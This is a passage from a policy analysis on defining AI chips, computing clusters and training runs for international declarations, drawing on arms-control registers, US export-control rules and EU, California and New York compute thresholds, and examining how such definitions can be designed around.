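Control is a better test than ownership because the state that owns a weapon may not be the one that can order its use. Greece leased several warships from the United States in the early 1990s, and a Greek admiral could send them to sea although the United States still owned them. The state that can order a weapon into use should include it in its total, and the owner can list it separately to avoid double counting. Drafters of AI declarations face a similar choice when a company owns chips in a foreign data centre.

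The number matters because without it a state could keep adding equipment to the exempt unit. The Soviet limit for armoured combat vehicles was 20,000, so the exemption for the rocket forces could raise the true total by no more than 8.5 percent. The signatories also capped land-based naval aircraft, which fell outside the main limits, at 430 for each alliance.

The Arms Trade Treaty sets no numerical limit on what states may leave out of their annual reports. Under Article 13(3), reports "may exclude commercially sensitive or national security information" (quoted in the Stimson Center's 2025 review of the annual reports). The reporting form has a box where a state can disclose that it withheld something, but readers still cannot tell whether it left out two missiles or 2,000.

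### Security reasons for exemptions

The rule works well when a government needs weapons for a limited task. Guards at a nuclear missile base need armoured vehicles, but not artillery or a whole division of tanks. The Soviet Union could therefore accept a limit on the number and type of vehicles without leaving its missiles unprotected. The published total covered all the rocket forces in the treaty area, so it did not reveal how many vehicles guarded a particular base.

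The Soviet argument about coastal defence is harder to accommodate. Yazov objected that the treaty would limit Soviet coastal forces while leaving the American navy free to grow. That was a reasonable complaint about a treaty that set limits, and the Soviet Union did lose equipment under the settlement. But it is a much weaker reason to leave tanks off a register, because the Soviet Union could declare them and still keep them.

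The experts of 2016 recognized that some states considered data on their military holdings sensitive. A small country with 40 air-defence launchers might fear that publishing the number would help a stronger neighbour plan an attack, and an exemption for exactly 40 launchers would reveal the same number. The country could instead declare a ceiling for the exemption, such as "no more than 100". Its neighbour would then know the maximum number of launchers the exemption could hide, but not the actual number.

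States would have a reason to ask for ceilings far above what they own, so other members would need to negotiate each ceiling and review it regularly. A treaty could also restrict the exact figures to its members, whereas UNROCA publishes its returns online. This restriction would not help a country whose most dangerous neighbour is also a member, and such a country may refuse to declare the category at all. The register should mark that category as withheld so that nobody mistakes the blank for a zero.

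## Defining AI chips and computing clusters

The United States has defined AI chips by cutoffs since October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell the most powerful ones to China. BIS has revised its rules repeatedly since then, and manufacturers have designed new chips to fit them. This history is the best record of how a definition of computing hardware holds up when manufacturers design around it.

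These rules control trade and do not require any country to declare the chips it has. Manufacturers lawfully and openly sold the chips they designed to comply with the rules. A register that used the same definitions would miss those chips.

### Chips with slower connections

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast and had fast connections to other chips. To measure speed, BIS multiplied the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it was working on, and set the cutoff at 4,800. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by length makes speeds at different lengths comparable. The cutoff for connections, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), was 600 gigabytes (GB) per second in and out of the chip, not counting transfers to or from its memory.

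Nvidia's A100 could carry out 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its connections ran at exactly 600 GB per second. BIS had evidently set both thresholds to cover this chip. The newer H100 was well above them, with a score of 15,824 and connections of 900 GB per second.

Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and the H800, which kept the processing speed of the A100 and H100 but lowered the connection speed to 400 GB per second. A chip counted only if it met both the processing and connection conditions, so the H800 did not count even though it scored more than three times the processing cutoff.

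Slower connections are a handicap when thousands of chips work on one model, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. None of those chips met the 2022 definition, so a truthful declaration based on it would have left out the whole cluster.

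### Processing performance and density

BIS dropped the connection test a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced it with two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

BIS used the density measure to prevent companies from combining many small chips to match a restricted one, according to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. If a manufacturer split an A100 into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 1,664 but the same density, about 6.0.

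Export Compliance Daily, a trade news service, lists the cutoffs. BIS applied a milder procedure to some sales in the lower tier.

| Tier | A chip counts if it has | Or if it has |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 to 4,800 and density from 1.6 to 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to 5.92 |

The three small chips would therefore fall in the upper tier. Four small chips would not, because each would have a TPP of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600. The density test makes splitting less attractive but does not rule it out.

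BIS said it wanted to cover chips that fell below the 2022 cutoffs but were still useful for training AI. The new test covered the A800 and H800. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds and chip areas of 826 mm² for the A100 and A800 and 814 mm² for the others.

| Chip | TPP | Density | Connections (GB per second) | Counted in October 2022? | Counted in October 2023? |
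|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | No | No |

The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. That is less than half the upper tier's cutoff of 4,800, but only 1.3 percent below the lower tier's 2,400. Its density of 2.9 is about half the upper tier's cutoff of 5.92 and 9 percent below the lower tier's 3.2. Crossing either of the lower tier's cutoffs would have subjected it to export controls. Its density is low because Nvidia based it on the H100's design, which uses a large chip, and limited its speed.

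*2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, puts legal shipments to China of chips designed to fit the export limits at more than a million. These included Nvidia's H20 and models from AMD and Intel, so all three companies were designing chips to fit the same limits.

The 2023 rule also had a partial role test. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that the rule excluded some chips not meant for data centres, such as certain high-end gaming chips. The exclusion applied only below a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card exceeded this limit, at about 5,300, so Nvidia released a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, at about 4,700. Combining the tests was sensible, because a manufacturer could not exempt a very fast chip just by marketing it to gamers.

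### Memory bandwidth

Neither test measured memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip reads data from its memory. Bandwidth can matter more than processing speed when a chip runs a trained model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read nearly all of the model's parameters again.

A model with 40 billion parameters of 8 bits each takes up 40 GB. The H20 reads 4,000 GB per second, so it can read the whole model 100 times a second and produce at most 100 tokens in that time for a single user. The H100 reads 3,350 GB per second and can produce at most about 84. The H20 has only 15 percent of the H100's processing speed, yet it would serve this user 19 percent faster.

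The comparison changes when many people use the model at once, because the chip can produce a token for each user every time it reads the parameters. Each token takes about 80 billion operations, two per parameter. At 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, the H20 reaches its limit at 3,700 tokens per second, or 37 users. The H100 could in principle reach almost 25,000 tokens per second. These figures ignore the memory that each conversation takes up, which lowers both limits. The H20 is therefore weak for training but strong for some ways of running models.

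A register meant to show how much AI a country can run, as well as train, needs a separate test for memory bandwidth. For example, a cutoff of 2,000 GB per second would have included the H20 but not the RTX 5090 gaming card, which has a bandwidth of about 1,800 GB per second. A chip should count if it meets either the processing test or the memory test.

### The rules since 2025

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 chip, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or connection bandwidth. In July the government said it would grant the licences.

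In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved some chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Because both limits apply, a manufacturer cannot get around the rule by reducing only one specification, as Nvidia did with an earlier rule in 2022.

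The rule names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, nearly seven times that of the H20. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than 1 percent below the cutoff, but AMD had launched it more than a year before the rule. In this case BIS fitted the cutoff to the chip, so a product just below a cutoff was not necessarily designed to fall there.

BIS also capped each product's sales to China at half the volume sold to US customers. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would give Chinese laboratories about four times as much computing power as China's factories could supply in the same year.

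The H200 was still a controlled chip under the 2023 definition, and only the chance of getting a licence to export it changed. A register can use the definition without the licensing policy, so that a chip stays on the form when a government decides to allow its sale.

BIS has also begun to set cutoffs for quantities. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required exporters to send BIS a certificate from the buyer before the first shipment of some orders above 253 million TPP. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that figure, which is equivalent to about 16,000 H100s. BIS never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

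The same November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls chips for data centres that rent out computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply a "significant" amount to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the cutoff as 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s. The rule took effect on 19 November. Its summary mentions no change to the January cutoffs for sales to China.

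### When a group of chips is a cluster

A cluster definition has to specify a minimum computing power and what connects the chips. The closest the United States has come to an AI declaration was an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. It required companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters. To count, a cluster had to be in a single data centre, have network connections of more than 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and have a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

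The order did not specify the bit length of those operations. About 101,000 H100s reach 10^20 with 16-bit numbers, but 51,000 are enough with 8-bit numbers, or 25,000 if the calculation also uses a shortcut that skips some zeros. "Theoretical maximum" suggests the 25,000 figure, but a company with 60,000 H100s could have counted 16-bit operations and argued that it had nothing to report. A cutoff in TPP avoids most of this problem because TPP adjusts for bit length, provided that the cutoff also rules out the shortcut.

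The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, set a far lower cutoff in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) covers any cluster with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s. It measures both in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same capacity as a given mix of chips. For speed, one H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,824. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory.

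It would take 107 H20s, which have 96 GB of memory each, to exceed the draft's speed cutoff, but only 14 to exceed its memory cutoff.

Under the draft, chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between their machines total more than 25 Gbit/s, or if they are networked to work on a task together. The US rule of November 2026 is broader than the 2023 order but narrower than the draft. It adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to operate as a unified whole, sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data.

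The definitions give very different results for the same hardware.

| Hardware | 2023 order | Draft treaty | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s in one data centre | Counts | Counts | Counts if more than 758 serve companies from the listed places |
| The same chips split between two linked sites | Each site counts only at 8-bit speed | Counts | Counts on the same condition |
| 112 H100s in 14 distant machines, training one model over the internet | Too small | Counts, because they work together | Too small |
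| 48 RTX 4090 gaming cards in one room | Too small | Counts if gaming cards are AI chips | Too small |

Companies have ordinary reasons to split a cluster, such as limits on power and cooling. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that these limits are pushing the largest clusters beyond a single data centre, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to connect the sites. The 2023 order was meant to cover clusters this large, with more than 100,000 chips, so a rule that counts each building separately would become less useful even if nobody tried to avoid it.

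Network speed is also becoming a less reliable test. Suppose two sites train copies of a model with 100 billion parameters and exchange a 16-bit update for every parameter after each training step. Each site then sends 1,600 gigabits per step, which takes 16 seconds at 100 Gbit/s and 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. But researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2023, with small language models, that sites can train separately for about 500 steps between exchanges. At that interval, even a 1 Gbit/s connection would add an average of only about three seconds per step.

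This has already worked outside the laboratory. In 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. Each machine held eight chips, half the draft treaty's cutoff. The draft would still cover them because they were working together, but an inspector who visited one machine could not tell from the hardware that it was working with others. INTELLECT-1 does not show that a developer could train a leading model this way, because training over slow connections is harder to organize and the largest clusters have far more than 112 chips.

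The draft's cutoff of 16 H100-equivalents is low enough that 48 RTX 4090s exceed it by speed, and the draft treats chips in the same place as a cluster even if nothing connects them. A large gaming café could therefore fall under the treaty if gaming cards count as AI chips. If they don't, someone could build a cluster from thousands of them outside the treaty. A drafter could exclude gaming cards in ordinary computers but include any that share a server or work together on a model.

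The November 2026 rule applies only to chips that BIS already controls, so a data centre could hold any number of chips just below the chip cutoff without reaching the cluster cutoff. A cluster definition should add up the computing power of all the processors in the cluster, including those below the chip cutoff.

### Whose chips count

A computing cluster can involve several countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) describes how the Singapore-based company Megaspeed International supplies computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Malaysia, Singapore and China could each claim that another country should declare the chips, or all three could declare them.

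For years, US export controls did not cover renting chips. BIS concluded in 2009 that its rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, and confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), another Wiley Rein alert. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported into China. SemiAnalysis found about 3 gigawatts of data centre capacity under construction in Malaysia, enough for roughly two million H100s, though not all of it was for Chinese customers.

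For weapons, the state that can order an item into use should declare it, but this rule does not fit rented chips well. The renter decides what the chips compute, but the owner can cut off access and the host country can send in inspectors. The renter may also change every month. A more practical rule is for the host country to declare every chip on its territory and name its owner and the owner's ultimate parent company. The renter's home country can then report capacity rented abroad in a separate column that is not added to the world total. Chips on a foreign military base should instead be declared by the state that runs the base, because the host usually cannot enter.

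Host countries would need information from data centre operators, and some of it may soon exist. Tang writes that under the November 2026 rule, overseas data centres that serve companies from China and several other countries must identify the end users.

A company should declare the most computing capacity it rented at any time in the year. If it rents 9,000 H100s for 30 days, its average over the year is 740, which is below the US rule's cutoff of 758. It must also add up capacity from different suppliers. A company that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres would have 7,000, but no data centre would be over the cutoff. Morrison Foerster has already advised operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese and other listed customers from the rest. This is legitimate compliance advice, but it shows how quickly a definition can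 lead companies to rearrange their networks.

A company's location alone does not show who controls it. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) reports guidance from May 2026 that the US licence requirement for advanced chips applies to subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they operate. A headquarters test is easy to apply, but a company can move its headquarters without moving its chips.

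The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) has also used an ownership cutoff. Its September 2025 rule extended restrictions to any company in which restricted companies together held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly. Two restricted companies with stakes of 30 and 25 percent would trigger the rule, but a single restricted company with 49 percent would not, even if it appointed the managers. BIS suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, so drafters should check its current status before copying it. An AI declaration could combine the ownership test with a test of control, such as the right to appoint most of the board or to direct what the chips compute.

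**Military and intelligence systems.** Governments will want to keep some clusters secret, and an unlimited exemption would be very hard to check. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that in China, importers can redirect chips after delivery, shell companies can hide the real users, and official policy blurs the line between civilian and military work. In any country, civilian and military programs can run on the same chips, so an owner can reclassify a cluster without changing the hardware.

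The ceiling on the Soviet rocket forces' vehicles is a useful model for limiting undeclared chips. If a state declares two million H100-equivalents and may withhold up to 100,000 more for defence and intelligence, the true total can be at most 5 percent higher than the declared one. Chips that a contractor runs for an intelligence agency should count against the same allowance. Otherwise a cloud company could leave out a whole data centre because one government client uses part of it.

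**Commercial uses.** The November 2026 rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose products or videos for users, because BIS does not consider them the same threat to national security. The exemption may be reasonable for a trade rule, and BIS requires a licence if a data centre later changes to a controlled use. But in a declaration, it would leave out chips that their owner could switch to training a language model. It is safer to count these chips and record their main use in a separate column.

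### H100-equivalents as a common unit

A common unit is useful because raw chip counts can mislead. Together, 100,000 H20s have less processing speed than 20,000 H100s. But the conversion depends heavily on which feature the auditor compares, as these figures from the manufacturers' specifications show.

| Chip | H100-equivalents by TPP | By memory size | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (80 GB version) | 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
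| H20 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| H200 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| MI325X | 1.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| RTX 4090 | 0.33 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A country with 10,000 H100s and 100,000 H20s has about 25,000 H100-equivalents measured by speed and 130,000 measured by memory. The speed figure is a better guide to how large a model the country could train, and the memory figure is a better guide to how large a model it could run.

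Newer chips make even the speed figure ambiguous. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The two measures agree for an H100 but not for Nvidia's B300, which is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The B300 performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 2.3 H100-equivalents. It also performs about 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 H100-equivalents. Developers can run many models with 4-bit numbers but often need longer ones for training. A definition should therefore name one bit length for training capacity and state separately how to measure capacity for running models.

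The unit also measures chips' theoretical maximum speed. Meta reported that its H100s reached only about 40 percent of that speed when it trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 of them. A rival chip with the same TPP but poorer software or slower connections might reach much less, so two countries with equal totals could have quite different capacities. Adjusting for this would require figures on actual performance, which companies could understate and outsiders could rarely check. The theoretical maximum is easier to verify because anyone can look it up.

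Governments should therefore declare how many chips of each model they have, and whoever runs the register should convert those counts to H100-equivalents using a published table. If the table later turns out to undervalue a chip, as a table based only on speed would undervalue the H20, analysts can recalculate the totals for earlier years. They could not do this if governments had reported only H100-equivalents.

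## Defining training runs and models

A declaration of chips shows only what a country could train, so a register also needs a category for training runs or finished models to show what it has trained. Legislators have already written several such categories, all with a cutoff based on training compute. The hardest part of drafting one is deciding which computation to count toward which model, because developers build models in stages and often start from an earlier model, sometimes another company's.

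### The legal cutoffs at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a cutoff of 10^23 FLOP for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a cutoff of 10^26 FLOP.

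| Rule | Cutoff | What it identifies | Does later training count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Models presumed to pose systemic risk | Yes, if the original developer does it or pays for it |
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, and the model can generate language, or images or video from text | General-purpose models | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU guidelines on modified models | More than a third of the original model's training compute | Companies that take on a developer's duties for a model they have modified | Only the modification counts |
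| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Frontier models | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Frontier models | Follows California's approach |

California's total covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, selected set of data), reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). New York's governor signed the amended RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Amendments to the AI Act that July did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into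 Force*.

The 10^23 FLOP cutoff is a shortcut for judging whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and a model below the cutoff is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The one-third rule has a fallback for a company that modifies someone else's model without knowing how much compute the original took. The company uses a threshold of one-third of 10^25 FLOP if the original poses systemic risk, and one-third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not.

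Proposals for international agreements differ more widely. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them and finds that four specify cutoffs. These four would ban training above cutoffs ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The strictest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, also limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP.

### Estimating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

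training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Predicting a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more, for a total of about six.

Suppose a model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens. The estimated training compute is 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP, 10 percent below the EU's cutoff for systemic risk.

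The developer then improves the model through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. If the model writes 7 trillion tokens of attempts, at two operations per parameter, that takes 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Training on the best 1 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter, takes another 0.6 × 10^24. The extra 2 × 10^24 brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the EU's cutoff but 11 percent of California's.

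This result depends on counting the attempts that the developer threw away. If only the operations that adjust parameters counted, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24 and the model would stay below the EU's cutoff. The European Commission asks developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. In its example, a developer that generates 100 private training samples and keeps the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100.

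A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their maximum speed and the share of that speed they achieved. With 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed, 9 × 10^24 FLOP would take a little over 26 days. If the developer assumed 45 percent for the same run, it would get 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP and have to notify the Commission.

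The guidelines accept an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30 percent. A developer could therefore report 7.7 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that took 10^25. A register could instead require a declaration whenever the upper end of the estimate passes the cutoff.

The guidelines count an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, so a developer that trains with 8-bit numbers must use the chip's 8-bit speed in the calculation. Using an H100's 16-bit speed would halve the result. California's law also covers integer operations, whereas the EU's cutoff mentions only floating-point ones. Developers rarely train large models with integers alone, but adding "integer or" before "floating-point" would make clear that the EU's cutoff includes integer operations.

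### Total and active parameters

The example model has 1 trillion parameters but uses only 100 billion for each token. Like many large models, it contains many groups of parameters, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are called active, and their number determines how much arithmetic training takes.

Mistakenly using the total parameter count in the formula gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model, ten times the correct figure. The mistake is easy to make because the European Commission defines the parameter count in its formula as the total. The Commission recommends the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token, and a drafter who copies the formula should keep that condition.

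Reported chip-hours can reveal when a compute estimate wrongly uses total parameters instead of active ones. DeepSeek reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, while using the total gives 6 × 10^25. The larger estimate is impossible because DeepSeek also reported about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which could have performed at most 2 × 10^25 operations even at their maximum 8-bit speed.

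A cutoff based on model size is even more sensitive to this choice. The table applies a cutoff of 500 billion parameters to the example model, V3 and Meta's dense model Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Counts by total? | Counts by active? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example model, before reinforcement learning | 1,000 billion | 100 billion | 9 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
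| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 | No | No |

Llama took by far the most compute to train, but neither version of the size test covers it. The Commission preferred a compute cutoff partly because compute reflects both model size and the amount of training data. Its guidelines list a model with 600 million parameters that took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and another, more than six times as large, that took only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP because its developer used far less data.

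Both parameter counts are still worth declaring. The total determines how much memory the model needs. At 8 bits per parameter, the example model takes up 1,000 GB, which requires at least 13 H100s. The active count determines how much arithmetic each token takes, and so how many users a given set of chips can serve.

### How capability can grow without adding to the count

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four techniques that could let a developer build a more capable model while staying below a cutoff.

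| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed change to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an existing model | Some rules may not count the extra training | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute |
| Learning from an existing model | Up to 10 times less training compute | Count the new model if the old one counts, or divide the cutoff by 10 |
| Adding parameters to an existing model | 20–76% less training compute | Reduce the cutoff by half, or by as much as four-fifths |
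| Using more computation for each request | About 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request | Convert the extra computation into training compute and add it to the total |

Pistillo and Villalobos warn that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They wrote before the Commission published its guidelines, which have closed some of the gaps.

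### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A company could train a teacher with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, keep it for internal use and sell a student trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the EU guidelines, the teacher's training compute does not count toward the student's total, so the student falls below the cutoff.

The AI Act may still cover the teacher. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may apply to models that companies never release. The guidelines support this where a company needs the model internally to provide a product or service in the EU. But a list that included only the teacher would not show that a smaller, cheaper model had learned many of the same skills.

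Dividing the cutoff by 10 for student models could be too strict, because the tenfold estimate partly reflects how much smaller students are than their teachers, rather than how much compute they save at equal performance. In one comparison that Pistillo and Villalobos include, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less training compute, a 2.5-fold reduction.

A rule that covers models distilled from large models avoids the need to estimate the saving from distillation. New York's original law covered models that developers made by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes distillation as training a smaller model "with similar capabilities". Lawmakers removed the clause in the 2026 amendment, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

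A new version would need to set a minimum amount of teacher output, because ordinary web pages already contain text from large models. It could cover any developer that knowingly trains on more than, say, 10 billion tokens from a model on the register. The developer would name the teacher instead of estimating its training compute, which an outside customer cannot know.

### Synthetic data

Developers also use models to write training material, known as synthetic data. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate private synthetic data but excludes synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell that data apart from other public text.

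Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 50 trillion tokens of practice problems and solutions. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 10^25 FLOP, equal to the EU's cutoff. If the developer keeps the data private, all of that computation counts toward the next model it trains on that data. If the developer publishes the data first, the wording of the guidelines lets it leave the computation out, although the next model learns the same things.

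This would be a form of reclassification, though probably an unattractive one, since competitors could download the data too. A simple fix is for developers to count all synthetic data that they or their affiliates generated or paid for, whether or not they published it. They could still leave out public data from unrelated sources.

### Building on an existing model

Under the guidelines, everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the main training run counts as part of the same model. A company therefore can't restart the compute count by giving each stage a new name. If it combines existing models or uses one as a starting point, it also has to include the compute used to train them. This closes part of the gap for models that grow by adding parameters. Such a model can still be more capable than expected from its total compute, because growing a model in stages can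 make training more efficient.

The rules are weaker when another company does the later work. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and releases it, and an independent company B trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The resulting model has taken 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the cutoff for systemic risk. But B used only 31 percent as much compute as A, so under the one-third rule B does not normally take on a developer's duties. A's model is still below the cutoff, so neither company has to notify the Commission.

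The gap grows when several companies work in sequence. If five unrelated companies each add 30 percent to the total compute they inherit, the last model has taken 3.7 times as much compute as the first, yet no company has passed the one-third cutoff. The Commission can still step in, because the cutoff is only indicative and the Commission can designate individual models. But someone would have to notice such a model before it could be added to a register.

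Pistillo and Villalobos chose a lower figure of 15 percent. They based it on experiments suggesting that a developer needs about 14.4 percent more training compute to reduce a model's prediction error by 2 percent, the smallest improvement they could distinguish from chance. They also wanted to leave out routine fine-tuning, which usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama, and few of their makers could have completed the paperwork a regulator would require.

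However, a percentage rule can leave out training that would take a model over a cutoff. If the example model's reinforcement learning had taken 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the total would have been 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. But that reinforcement learning would have been only 13 percent of the original training, so a 15 percent rule would have excluded it and kept the model below the cutoff. Small amounts of training can also have large effects. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with between 0.1 and 1 percent of the original compute.

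A safer rule would require any company that trains a model further to add its own compute to the total already used, and to declare the resulting model if the sum passes the cutoff. To spare hobbyists and small firms, the rule could exempt anyone who adds less than a fixed amount, such as 10^23 FLOP. It would also require developers to publish the total for each model they release, because company B needs that figure to calculate its own total.

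### More computation at the time of use

A developer can get better answers from a finished model by letting it reason for longer, or by having it produce many answers and choosing the best. Neither method adds to the training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that the gains usually level off after 100 to 1,000 times the normal computation per request. The gains continue further in mathematics and coding, where 100,000 to a million times more computation per request can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training compute.

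They propose adding an equivalent amount to the training total. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, they put the normal computation at about 10^11 operations per request. If the developer used 10^14 per request instead, they would count the model as if it had been trained with 10^26 FLOP.

This would be difficult to apply in a register because the owner can change the setting at any time, so the same model could be above the cutoff one day and below it the next. Cost limits the practice somewhat, since a thousand times more computation makes each answer about a thousand times more expensive. But a government might be willing to pay that for a few important problems, such as finding weaknesses in a rival's software.

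*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that compute cutoffs can help regulators identify potentially capable models during training but do not govern what happens afterwards. A better fix is therefore to ask for more information on the form. Developers could declare the most computation they allow per request and test the model at that setting. The declaration of chips shows how much computation a country has for running models.

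### More efficient methods

Better training methods reduce the compute a developer needs for the same result. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10^25 FLOP model with 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which favours compute cutoffs, calls this a key challenge for them.

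No rule for counting operations can solve this problem, because the missing operations were never performed. A definition can compare performance instead. An early draft of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. Developers would have judged this with common benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. This kind of clause stays relevant as methods improve, but somebody must choose the benchmarks and replace them once most models score near 100 percent. The other option is to lower the cutoff regularly.

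### The dispute over compute as a measure

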